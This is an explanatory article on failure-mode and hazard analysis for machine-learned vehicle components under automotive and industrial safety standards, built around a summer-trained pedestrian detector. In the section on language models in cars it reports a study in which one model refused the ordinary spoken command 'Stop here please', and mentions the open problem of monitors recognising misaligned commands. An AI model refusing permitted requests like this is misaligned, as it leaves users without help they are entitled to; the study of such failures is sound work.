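# Failure-mode analysis of machine-learning development under safety standards

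## Hazard analysis and how machine-learned components are made

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a design could hurt someone and trace the causes while they can still change the design or how people will operate it. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis* call this "investigating an accident before it happens". Safety standards for cars, aircraft, trains, industrial equipment and medical devices all require some form of hazard analysis.

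Many of these products now contain components whose behaviour nobody wrote down as rules. A camera system that detects pedestrians, for example, learned to do so from many photographs in which people had marked the pedestrians. Many of the possible faults in such a component arise while its makers choose, take and mark the photographs, so an analysis of the finished product alone will miss them. The idea that safety depends on how engineers work is older than machine learning. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the car industry's standard for faults in electronics and software, lists the development process, from writing requirements to validation, among the influences on safety.

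### Hazards, faults and insufficiencies

A car with automated emergency braking is driving at night on a road without street lamps. A pedestrian in dark clothes steps into the road, and the car does not brake.

Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* reproduces the standard's definition of *harm* as physical injury or damage to people's health. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm that arises from how a system behaves, in this case a car that keeps its speed with a person in its path. The companion standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) treats the surrounding scenario, such as the dark road, as contributing to harm without being its source. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

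A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a part, function or process step can fail. In emergency braking, for example, the car may not brake, or may brake late, too weakly, or when it shouldn't. ISO gives an example of unneeded braking in which a car on a highway brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

The missed pedestrian can have quite different causes. Suppose a memory chip in the camera unit wears out. The worn-out chip is a *fault*, an abnormal condition that can make something fail. It causes the unit to compute a distance of 80 metres when the pedestrian is 20 metres away. This gap between the computed value and the true one is an *error*. The brakes then stay off, which is the *failure*. A worn-out chip is a *random hardware fault*. Nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail, but such failures follow a probability distribution, and engineers can estimate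 their rate fairly well.

Now suppose the chip is fine but a programmer has confused feet with metres. Every car of that model has the mistake, and it recurs under the same conditions. This is a *systematic fault*, which people introduce during specification, design or production. Fitting a second, identical computer does not help, since both will produce the same error.

Suppose a car fails to stop for a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road. The hardware is sound and the program does what its designers intended, but the pedestrian detector is poor at recognising dark clothing in low light. ISO 21448 calls this a *functional insufficiency*, a shortfall of specification or performance that can cause hazardous behaviour although nothing has broken. A specification that mentions pedestrians only at marked crossings would be an insufficiency of specification, and a camera with too short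 a range in the dark would be an insufficiency of performance. Either kind has no effect until a *triggering condition* activates it, which here is the dark coat on the unlit road. The same car would have stopped in daylight. How much the insufficiency matters depends on the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which an automated function is designed to work. If that domain includes unlit roads, the manufacturer has to address the detector's poor recognition of dark clothing.

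This kind of problem predates machine learning. The MIT notes describe an airliner that landed in Warsaw in a crosswind, one wheel first, on a runway wet enough for the tyres to aquaplane. Its logic allowed reverse thrust only when each main landing-gear strut carried 6.3 tons and the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft was on the ground but did not meet these conditions, and the pilots could not override the logic.

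ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but treats them separately because the remedies differ. The distinction is especially unclear for learned components. A gap in the training data arises during development, as a systematic fault does, and then appears on the road as a performance insufficiency.

### Three directions of analysis

An analyst can approach the missed pedestrian from either end of the story or from the middle.

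*Inductive* analysis works forward from a possible failure to its effects. Suppose the detector reports an empty road when a person is standing in it. The planning software then sends no brake command, and the car hits the person at full speed unless a radar detects what the camera missed. The usual inductive method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes through a table of such failures one by one.

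*Deductive* analysis works backward from an unwanted event to its causes. The analyst starts with an event such as "car strikes pedestrian at night without braking" and asks what could cause it. The brake command may have been lost, or it may never have been issued, perhaps because the detector was weak in the dark and slush also blocked the radar. A fault tree records this reasoning as a diagram, with AND and OR gates joining the causes.

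*Exploratory* analysis starts from a deviation or an unsafe action and looks for its causes and effects. For example, the pedestrian's position might reach the planner half a second late. The cause might be an overloaded processor, or tracking software that waits for several matching frames before it reports anything. The effect is that a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres during the delay. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts identify such deviations systematically by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each intended function. STPA, a newer exploratory method, looks for unsafe commands in a model of controllers and feedback.

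The direction of the analysis affects what an analyst is likely to overlook. According to the MIT notes, analysts doing an FMEA consider failures one at a time, spend as much effort on harmless failures as on dangerous ones, and must already know the failure modes. A fault tree can represent combinations of failures, and it involves less wasted work because it contains only what is relevant to the event at the top. But it includes only the causes that its author thinks of. The notes show part of a real fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which has no branch for a controller failing to notice an alert on the screen. HAZOP depends heavily on the judgement of the engineers taking part.

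### The FMEA worksheet

The US military developed FMEA in the 1940s, according to *FMEA*, a guide from the American Society for Quality. The method is essentially a form that a team of people with different jobs fills in, and it has two main types.

A *design FMEA* has rows for the parts or functions of the finished product. The MIT notes give an example row for the main hoist motor of an overhead crane. The failure mode is that the motor does not move, and the possible causes include defective bearings and broken springs. The immediate effect is that the hoist cannot lift. The effect on the whole crane is that the load stays suspended, held by the brake.

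A *process FMEA* has rows for the steps people or machines take to make the thing. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a bicycle: one can analyse the bicycle, its tyre, or its assembly. A design FMEA might cover a burst tyre, and a process FMEA a tyre that the worker fits badly. Process FMEA is also used outside factories. The form in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* has nine columns and begins with a numbered list of process steps.

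*A Meta-model for Process Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (PFMEA)* (Höfig, Klein and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot arm that assembles a small roller from a plastic roll, an axle and two metal discs. In the last assembly step, the arm picks up the roll and may crush it.

| Column | What the team enters | The roller |
|---|---|---|
| Process step | What should happen | Mount the roll on the second disc |
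| Failure mode | How the step can go wrong | Crimping |
| Effect | What follows for the product or its user | Damaged plastic roll |
| Severity (S) | How bad the effect is | 5 |
| Cause | Why the failure happens | The arm's clutch squeezes the roll |
| Occurrence (O) | How often it happens | 4 |
| Controls | What already prevents or catches it | A worker looks at the finished roller |
| Detection (D) | How likely the controls are to miss it | 5 |
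| RPN | S × O × D | 100 |
| Action | What to change, who does it, by when | Different arm, laser scanner |

The *risk priority number* ranks the rows so that the team knows where to begin:

RPN = S × O × D

Each rating usually runs from 1 to 10, so the RPN can range from 1 to 1,000. Höfig and colleagues go no higher than 5 for each rating, and their crimping row comes to 5 × 4 × 5 = 100. They then switch to a robot arm that crimps less often and add a laser scanner that detects the damage better than the worker did. This lowers the RPN to 5 × 2 × 2 = 20. Severity stays at 5 because a crushed roll is as bad as before. The same arm can also crimp a part when it mounts the axle, but the designers rated the severity of that failure at only 2, and its original RPN was 40.

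People misread the detection column because its number goes up as detection gets worse. Quality Magazine describes the scale as running from "almost certain" to "absolute uncertainty". Rismani and colleagues reverse it, from least to most likely to be detected. A factory that used their wording with the usual formula could lower its RPNs by inspecting less.

Teams often choose a cut-off for the risk priority number (RPN) and work until every row falls below it. In ASQ's example, a manufacturer of packaged tablets brought all its RPNs under 125. The carmakers' manual, AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2008), advises against such thresholds and against treating the RPN as the main measure of risk.

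### How a supervised model is made

In supervised learning, engineers give an algorithm many examples with the right answer for each, and the algorithm adjusts a model until the model's answers come close to the given ones. The *machine-learning pipeline* is the whole process from the first decision about data to the model in use. *Machine Learning Pipeline for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, defines it as a structured sequence of processes for developing, deploying and maintaining a model. Teams divide the pipeline differently, some into as many as eleven steps. For a pedestrian detector, the steps are roughly as follows.

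Designers of a machine-learned component first have to request data. An ordinary component has a written specification of its functions, but for a learned component the specification "is a set of training examples", according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The designers therefore have to state how many images they need and how these should vary, for instance in lighting. They often train a trial model on increasing amounts of data, plot its accuracy, and use this learning curve to estimate how much data they need to reach a given accuracy. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) sets out a separate life cycle for datasets, from safety analysis and requirements to maintenance.

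Drivers then collect the images with camera cars, and engineers discard unusable files and convert the rest to a common format. Next, a person labels every image by drawing a box around each object and giving it a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". A missing box, a badly placed box or a wrong class can damage the result.

The team splits the labelled images, often at random. Most go into the training set. The engineers use a smaller share to compare versions of the model, and they hold back a test set that they never use for training.

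Training comes next. The model is a formula f with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written together as θ. For an image xᵢ with the label yᵢ, a loss function ℓ gives a penalty that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. The algorithm changes θ in small steps to reduce the average penalty over all N training images:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Every image counts equally in this average unless the engineers add weights. If 1 percent of the images show people at night, a model can do badly on nearly all of them and still have a low average. The National Academies note more generally that learning methods favour common cases and make more mistakes in rare ones. The algorithm also takes no account of why an answer is right. One system meant to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

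Evaluation means running the trained model on the test set and counting its mistakes. A single overall score can hide mistakes on night-time pedestrians, just as the average loss does, so the National Academies recommend measuring errors separately for each driving scenario. They also want a separate team to specify and collect the verification data, because people who share assumptions tend to leave out the same things.

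Once the team is satisfied with the results, it deploys the model by copying the same parameters into every car. It then has to monitor how the model performs, because conditions in use may differ from those in the data. A medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital, for example, can do worse at a hospital with many veterans or rural patients. A team that monitors well sends the difficult cases back to the start of the pipeline as requests for new data.

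### A detector that has never seen winter

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell its pedestrian detector in Sweden, and the operational design domain includes winter roads. The data request specifies "urban streets, by day and by night" but includes no requirement about seasons. The camera cars collect 100,000 images between May and September, and none of them contain snow.

No one makes a mistake in the later steps. The labellers draw every box correctly, and the engineers split the images at random, so the test set comes from the same summer as the training set. The sum in the formula above has no term for a person in a padded coat against a snowbank, so nothing in training pushes the parameters towards recognising one. The model may still recognise some of these people, since much about a human figure stays the same in winter, but that would be luck. If the model finds 98 percent of the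 pedestrians in the test set, that figure is accurate for summer but doesn't measure how well the model performs in winter.

In December the cars begin to fail to detect people, and every car has this fault because they all use the same parameters. The fault will return every winter until someone collects winter images and retrains the model.

A code review cannot find this, because the training script and the program that runs the model in the car are both correct. The parameters are millions of numbers, and a reader could not point to any one of them as wrong. The National Academies warn that the usual software checks, including static and dynamic analysis and tracing code back to its requirements, may not be sufficient for learned components. Tracing would find no problem here, since the images match the request perfectly.

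Anyone who compares the data request with the operational design domain can see the omission. A process FMEA would list it in one ordinary row, with "write the data request" as the step, "a season is missing" as the failure mode, and a car that does not brake for someone in the snow as the effect. The detection rating would be close to 10, because the only control was a test set with the same gap.

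## What the automotive standards require: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

A manufacturer that puts a learned pedestrian detector into a production car has three main ISO documents to work with. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to components that use AI. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue sooner than a full standard.

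### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

Work under ISO 26262 begins with a *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA). A team considers how a vehicle function could malfunction, pairs each malfunction with a driving situation, and rates the pair on three scales from part 3 of the standard.

*Severity* describes the injuries, from S0 (none) through S1 (light or moderate) and S2 (severe, but people probably survive) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal). *Exposure* describes how often the car is in that situation. E4 means more than 10 percent of operating time, E3 means 1 to 10 percent, E2 means less than 1 percent, and E1 is for very rare situations. *Controllability* describes whether the driver or someone else can prevent the harm. C1 means at least 99 percent of people would prevent it, C2 means at least 90 percent would, and C3 means less than 90 percent would.

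Together the ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D. QM, for "quality management", means the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. A hazard rated zero on any scale also needs no ASIL.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
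| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

An easy way to remember the table is to add the three digits. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and any lower sum gives QM.

Suppose an emergency braking system stops a car at full force on a motorway with nothing ahead. A truck behind could run into the car and kill people, so the team chooses S3. The team estimates that another vehicle follows closely for 5 percent of driving time, which is E3. The truck driver has hardly any time to react, which is C3. The digits add up to 9, so the hazard gets ASIL C. A colleague who estimates close following at 15 percent of driving time would choose E4 and get ASIL D. If the designers limit the system to brief, mild braking, the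 team might justify S2 and C2. With exposure still at E3, the sum falls to 7, which is ASIL A.

When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the failure's controllability rating depends heavily on whether a human is driving. If a human driver has to watch the road, many drivers will stop in time without the system's help. In a driverless car nobody can step in, so the same detector failure is rated C3.

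The team then writes a *safety goal* for each hazard, for example that the car must not brake hard without cause. The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, as do the requirements that engineers derive from it, down to individual pieces of software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the ASIL as the degree of rigour required of developers. The assumption is that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For software, the emphasis is much more on how carefully people worked than on measuring how often the result is wrong.

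### Safety analyses at different ASILs

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* contains the rules for safety analyses, for splitting an ASIL between redundant elements, and for finding dependent failures. The safety analyses can be inductive, like an FMEA, or deductive, like a fault tree.

How much analysis a team must do depends on the ASIL. Tables in the parts on system and hardware design highly recommend inductive analysis at every level from A to D. They make no recommendation for deductive analysis at ASIL A, recommend it at B, and highly recommend it at C and D. A team working at ASIL A can therefore use an FMEA alone. At ASIL C it would normally add a fault tree and would have to justify leaving one out.

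The rules on splitting an ASIL matter for learned components too. Engineers can meet an ASIL D requirement with two elements that each meet ASIL B, provided that the two are sufficiently independent. Two pedestrian detectors may not be independent even if they come from different suppliers. If both suppliers trained on the same summer images, both detectors may miss the same person in the snow. An analysis of dependent failures that covers only the wiring and the power supply would not reveal this.

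### Which software methods suit a learned component

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. In August 2018, a few months before the current edition came out, Salay and Czarnecki checked which of the previous edition's process requirements still made sense for a supervised model. They counted 83 methods, including coding rules, design principles, and ways of reviewing and testing code.

They identified two obstacles. The first is the lack of a specification, since nobody can write complete rules for what counts as a pedestrian. A training set cannot replace a specification because it is a finite list of examples, whereas a specification covers every possible input. The second is that people cannot interpret many kinds of model, such as neural networks, so reviewers cannot read them as they would a program.

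To estimate how much each obstacle costs, they calculated a score for each ASIL, written here as a:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all the methods m of one type, such as testing. C(m) is 1 if the method is still usable and 0 otherwise. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL and 1 if it recommends it. For example, if one highly recommended method is no longer usable and two recommended methods still are, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The average scores over the four ASILs were as follows.

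| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

About half of all the methods become unusable without a specification. A lack of interpretability hardly affects testing but rules out three quarters of the verification methods. These scores are rough because they depend on yes-or-no judgements by two people. They also leave out the case where both specification and interpretability are missing, which matters most for a pedestrian detector because it usually lacks both.

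Their verdicts on the individual requirements vary a great deal.

| Part 6 requirement | Examples | For a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | Naming conventions, strong typing | Generally not applicable |
| Design principles for code | No recursion, few pointers | Not applicable |
| Fault tolerance | Range checks, redundancy | Applicable |
| Specification | Complete description of behaviour | Partly applicable |
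| Unit testing | Fault injection, interface tests | Generally applicable, with changes |
| Structural coverage | Share of branches that the tests run | Needs substitutes |
| Verification | Walk-through, formal proof | Depends on interpretability |

The table does not show that learned models complicate testing. In ordinary software, a programmer can fix every error on a known input, so the standard treats each failed test as serious, but a learned model nearly always fails some of its tests. Part 6 makes no allowance for a small failure rate in software, although engineers accept one in hardware because they cannot eliminate random faults.

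Salay and Czarnecki also proposed adding a requirement that a team show it needs machine learning before using it. The task "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs a learned component, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" may not, because ordinary programs can find obstacles with lidar and radar. If the purpose is to avoid hitting people, the obstacle detector may be enough.

If a team needs machine learning, it would write the strongest partial specification it can. For example, anything taller than eight feet is almost certainly not a pedestrian, and a pedestrian is still a pedestrian if it starts to snow. The team would also write requirements for the dataset, including more examples where mistakes are more dangerous, and check that these requirements cover the possible inputs.

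### From triggering condition to harm in ISO 21448

ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe if it works as its designers intended. A detector that misses people in the snow may be working exactly as built, so ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF).

In the chain of causes that ISO describes, a triggering condition, such as a padded coat in front of a snowbank, activates a functional insufficiency in one element of the car. That element produces a wrong output, called an *output insufficiency*, such as an empty list of pedestrians. This may lead to *hazardous behaviour* of the whole vehicle, such as not slowing down. Harm follows if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time.

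The chain can break at the step from the element to the vehicle. Suppose the car also has a radar that detects the person, so the car brakes despite the camera's mistake. The camera then has a *multiple-point* functional insufficiency, meaning that it is dangerous only in combination with an insufficiency elsewhere. In a car with no other sensor, the same weakness would be a *single-point* insufficiency. The training data are equally bad in both cars, but the consequences differ, so an analysis of the training alone cannot establish how serious the gap is.

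Human behaviour can also be part of the chain of events that leads to harm. ISO gives the example of a motorway assistant that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and a camera monitors the driver for inattention. Harm requires three things to coincide: one condition causes the assistant to steer wrongly, the driver is not paying attention, and another condition causes the camera to miss the inattention. ISO classes the inattention as *indirect misuse* because it prevents the driver from correcting the steering error but doesn't cause it. Switching on a motorway function in a town, where it fails to detect a stop sign, is *direct misuse* and can itself be a triggering condition.

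Unlike HARA, the process in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of the current standard, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. The winter pedestrian starts as an unknown unsafe scenario. Once somebody thinks of snow, it becomes a known unsafe one, and the team can retrain the detector or forbid its use in winter. Developers are supposed to shrink both unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

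The manufacturer sets a criterion for what is acceptable, such as at most one accident in a certain number of kilometres, which it can derive from traffic statistics. It then sets a target for the tests, such as a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, but this process does not produce an ASIL.

### The process FMEA in Annex G

The 2019 document ended with Annex G, a two-page annex on training. ISO warned there that machine-learning training can introduce systematic faults, and that a manufacturer may therefore need to develop its data collection and learning system according to safety standards.

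The annex describes much the same pipeline as for the pedestrian detector, with data from test tracks and simulation as well as ordinary roads, and possibly a check of the annotations. After training, the engineers first test the model on the training data and collect more data if it fails. Since a model can pass this test by learning coincidences in that data, ISO suggests a further test on separately collected and annotated data.

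Testing finds many limitations, but the annex also recommends techniques such as a process FMEA "to analyse and eliminate possible sources of bias". Its example issues include the coverage and diversity of vehicles and drivers, routes and driving conditions, structured tests, annotation, and the checking of annotations.

Anyone who applied this list to the summer-trained detector would almost certainly think of the seasons on reaching "driving conditions". The separate test data might not have helped, because a second team driving other streets in the same July would also collect images without snow.

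The annex contains no worksheet, rating scales or completed example. Its list stops at annotation, although faults can also enter when engineers choose the loss function or split the data. The annex is also informative, which in ISO's language means that following it is optional. In the 2019 document, only the statements of objectives were binding, and a manufacturer could claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it had achieved them.

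ISO reworked the annexes for the 2022 standard, which has no Annex G. The material on training is now in section D.2 of Annex D, which covers "specific aspects of SOTIF" and also gives guidance on subjects such as communication between vehicles. Annex D is informative, so the analysis of training is still optional. ISO also extended the standard to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on what to do once the cars are on the road.

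### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, November 2024) surveyed research, standards and laws. It concluded that the car industry's standards lagged behind general AI standards in recognising how much depends on data and in considering the whole life of a system. ISO/PAS 8800, published the following month, has one clause on data and another on the time after release, including how to retrain a model and approve it again.

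ISO/PAS 8800 is mainly about machine learning, but it doesn't go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the AI elements of production vehicles. Its scope is broader than that of ISO 21448, which is for functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. ISO notes that a controller that uses AI to tune an engine, for example, would fall under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

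Section 6.7 of the document contains a causal model with a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root causes, and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. ISO uses the causal model to explain where functional insufficiencies come from, and to derive safety requirements and measures against the risk. For the winter detector, the chain would begin with the data request and end with an empty list of pedestrians. ISO 21448 starts from the weak machine-learning model, after the steps where the developers could have intervened.

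The dataset life cycle in section 11.4 begins with a *dataset safety analysis*, which precedes the data requirements. ISO gives this analysis more space than any other step in the cycle. The order affects cost as well as safety. If analysts think of snow before the requirements exist, they can add a line to the data request, but if they think of it after training, drivers have to wait for winter to collect the missing data.

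Clause 13 covers the safety analysis of the AI system itself, focusing on insufficiencies. It has one section on analysis techniques and another on analysis that starts from test results. The second suits learned models because engineers often discover a weakness only when a model fails, and then have to look for the reason. Suppose the detector misses 30 pedestrians in testing. An analyst reviewing the images might notice that 20 of the pedestrians carry umbrellas, and then check how many umbrellas the training set contains.

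Two of the annexes, both informative, help with methods. Annex C is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, the kind of analysis Salay and Czarnecki carried out in 2018. Annex E is an example of STPA.

All this is supposed to support an *assurance argument*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the AI system is acceptably safe in the particular project. Much of the evidence comes from the dataset work, the safety analyses and the tests.

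ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, for which ISO refers to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specialised standards. This exclusion makes sense, because whether a missed pedestrian is dangerous depends on the car's speed, brakes, other sensors and driver. But a machine-learning team therefore cannot use the document on its own. Somebody else has to tell the team which mistakes are dangerous and how rare they must be, and the team turns this into requirements for the model. If the vehicle engineers never considered winter, the model's requirements may omit it too.

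ISO also relates the document to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a cross-industry report on AI in safety functions. Following ISO 26262 may be enough for the simplest class of AI technology in that report.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

Two further documents deal with automated driving as a whole. One is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case (also called an assurance argument) covering the vehicle and how people operate and maintain it. It gives long lists of topics the case must address, including machine learning. The developer chooses the methods and must justify the choice, and an independent assessor reviews the result.

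ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) is also built around a safety case. ISO intends it for level 3 and 4 automation. At level 3 the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over, and at level 4 it needs no such person within its operational design domain. A manufacturer has to define criteria for acceptable risk, derive safety requirements from them, design and test the vehicle to meet those requirements, and monitor it in use, which includes handling crashes and managing software changes.

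The clauses in ISO/TS 5083 typically state objectives, then requirements and recommendations, and then "example solutions", such as the organisation of a robotaxi service. Annex B applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

Even together, these documents may not be enough for a manufacturer to show that its car is safe. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) study cars in which one learned system handles everything from sensors to steering. They consider such a system difficult to justify by standards alone, because validated standards for it are lacking. Their team, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, uses a checklist from factory quality control. They divide development into three phases and examine the steps of each under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials,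 measurement and environment. Process FMEA also came to machine learning from manufacturing.

### Do the standards name a procedure?

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) write that ISO/PAS 8800 presents what a team needs to achieve, but that standards rarely dictate how. Some engineers complain about this lack of practical guidance. The thesis draws on twelve interviews with industry professionals and researchers, plus six more to evaluate its proposals. Some practitioners knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations largely lacked formal arrangements for following it. Difficulties arose throughout development.

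In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO considers it impossible to set detailed process or product requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because AI has many uses in vehicles, with different safety requirements, and the technology is changing fast. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument in each project.

The history of part 6 supports ISO's choice not to prescribe a particular test for image-recognition networks in 2024. Part 6 set detailed rules for the technology known at the time, and some of them became useless when the technology changed. For example, "no recursion" is sensible advice for a programmer but is meaningless for a trained network. If ISO had prescribed a test in 2024, manufacturers might already be applying it to systems that work differently.

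But this argument is much stronger for products than for processes. Whether the model is a small classifier or a very large network, someone has to decide what data to collect, people or programs have to label the data, engineers have to split it, and someone has to decide when the model is good enough. A process FMEA of these steps would need only modest revisions if the architecture changed. ISO recommended the method in 2019, so the range of applications did not prevent it from naming one.

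The complaint is also too broad. Besides the process FMEA in Annex G, a note to the 2019 document lists fault trees, HAZOP, FMEA and STPA as methods that can increase confidence. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on analysis techniques and a worked STPA example. The documents don't require engineers to use a particular method on the training process, or give them a standard form to fill in. Two manufacturers can therefore both claim to have analysed their data collection even if one spent three weeks on it and the other an afternoon.

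The interviews are not enough to establish how much this matters. There were few of them, and the document was less than two years old, so some companies may not have got round to it yet. ISO seems to see a need for more practical help. In June 2026 it began work on two technical reports, one on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases and the other titled *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

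### Language models in the car

ISO/PAS 8800 works best when the manufacturer, or a supplier under its direction, controls the training data. Car makers often lack that control with large language models, which they have begun to use for spoken commands and are considering for driving decisions. A company like OpenAI or Google trains such a model for general use, and the car maker cannot inspect the training data, let alone carry out a dataset safety analysis before collection.

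*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects an assurance argument. The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, drew up an argument that a car will not steer too late when a language model turns the driver's words into commands. One of its two branches concerns *latency*, the delay before the model answers, which the team treats under ISO 21448. The other concerns *value alignment*, meaning that the system behaves in line with human values and intentions. ISO/PAS 8800 covers value alignment in only a few short sections, with suggestions such as adversarial testing and writing the desired values into the system.

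They then tested an open-source system called Talk2Drive with four language models. A person spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking. Speech-recognition software transcribed them, and the language model picked a driving command.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, with an average of 1.8 seconds from speech to command. A car at 50 km/h covers about 25 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons at length before it answers, once took 105 seconds, in which the same car would travel nearly 1.5 kilometres. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another case, the speech recogniser returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a left lane change.

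Feakins and colleagues conclude that the existing solutions under both ISO documents are incomplete for language models in cars. They could not complete parts of their argument, such as how a safety monitor would recognise a misaligned command. They intended the 30 commands to show that such failures can happen, and the sample is too small to estimate how often. The delays will also soon be out of date, since all four models have newer successors.

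The problem of control will last longer. A car maker could fine-tune a bought-in model on driving commands, but it would still not know how the model was originally trained. Fine-tuning would also create work, because it changes the model's weights and, as Ullrich and colleagues point out, makes earlier validation obsolete.

### Revisions under way in December 2026

ISO is revising most of these documents. A third edition of ISO 26262 is to replace the 2018 edition. Of the three parts most relevant here, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* is furthest along. It is a draft international standard, and a twelve-week ballot on it opened on 14 October 2026, so voting runs into January. According to ISO, the comment period on a working draft of part 9, which contains the rules for safety analyses, closed on 3 March. Part 3, which contains the HARA, has also reached a working draft, and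 ISO plans to rename it from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL expected publication in 2027 and listed AI among the subjects that needed updating.

ISO/PAS 8800 is to become a full international standard in several parts. Part 1, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, covers definitions and concepts. It was still a preliminary item in March 2026 and became a registered project on 7 October. The 2024 text of ISO/PAS 8800 remains in use until the new standard is ready. In December 2025, ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision, eight months after publishing it. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current.

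Part 8 of ISO 26262, "Supporting processes", contains the rules on how far engineers may trust their software tools. In Annex G, ISO suggested treating some steps of training as tools under those rules, because a faulty tool can put an error into a safety-related component or fail to detect one. For example, a labelling program could shift every bounding box by ten pixels.

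## What industrial, aviation, rail and medical standards require

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of the older IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for electronic safety systems in general. The National Academies call general standards like IEC 61508 "horizontal" because they cover a technology wherever people use it, and call standards for single sectors "vertical". Railways and machine builders have vertical standards that draw on IEC 61508, while aviation and medicine developed their own.

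### Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers *safety functions*. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. For example, a switch on the gate of a robot cell cuts power to the arm when a worker opens the gate.

Part 1 requires a hazard and risk analysis of the equipment. Engineers use it to work out how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and express this as a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means it fails fewer than 1 in 10 times when needed, SIL 2 fewer than 1 in 100, SIL 3 fewer than 1 in 1,000 and SIL 4 fewer than 1 in 10,000. If the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once a year and the operator accepts one burst tank in a hundred years,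 the shutdown system may fail at most 1 time in 100, so it needs SIL 2.

These rates suit hardware that wears out. For software, the SIL mainly determines which development methods the standard recommends, as the ASIL does in cars. Part 3, on software, lists four methods of failure analysis: fault trees, event trees, cause-consequence diagrams and software functional failure analysis. An event tree starts from one event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works or fails. A cause-consequence diagram joins an event tree to a fault tree, and software functional failure analysis resembles an FMEA of the program's functions. Part 3 recommends failure analysis at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4.

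The standard's current edition dates from 2010 and has almost nothing on AI. One line in a table advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements. Its main contribution is a way of classifying AI by what it does and how well engineers can check it.

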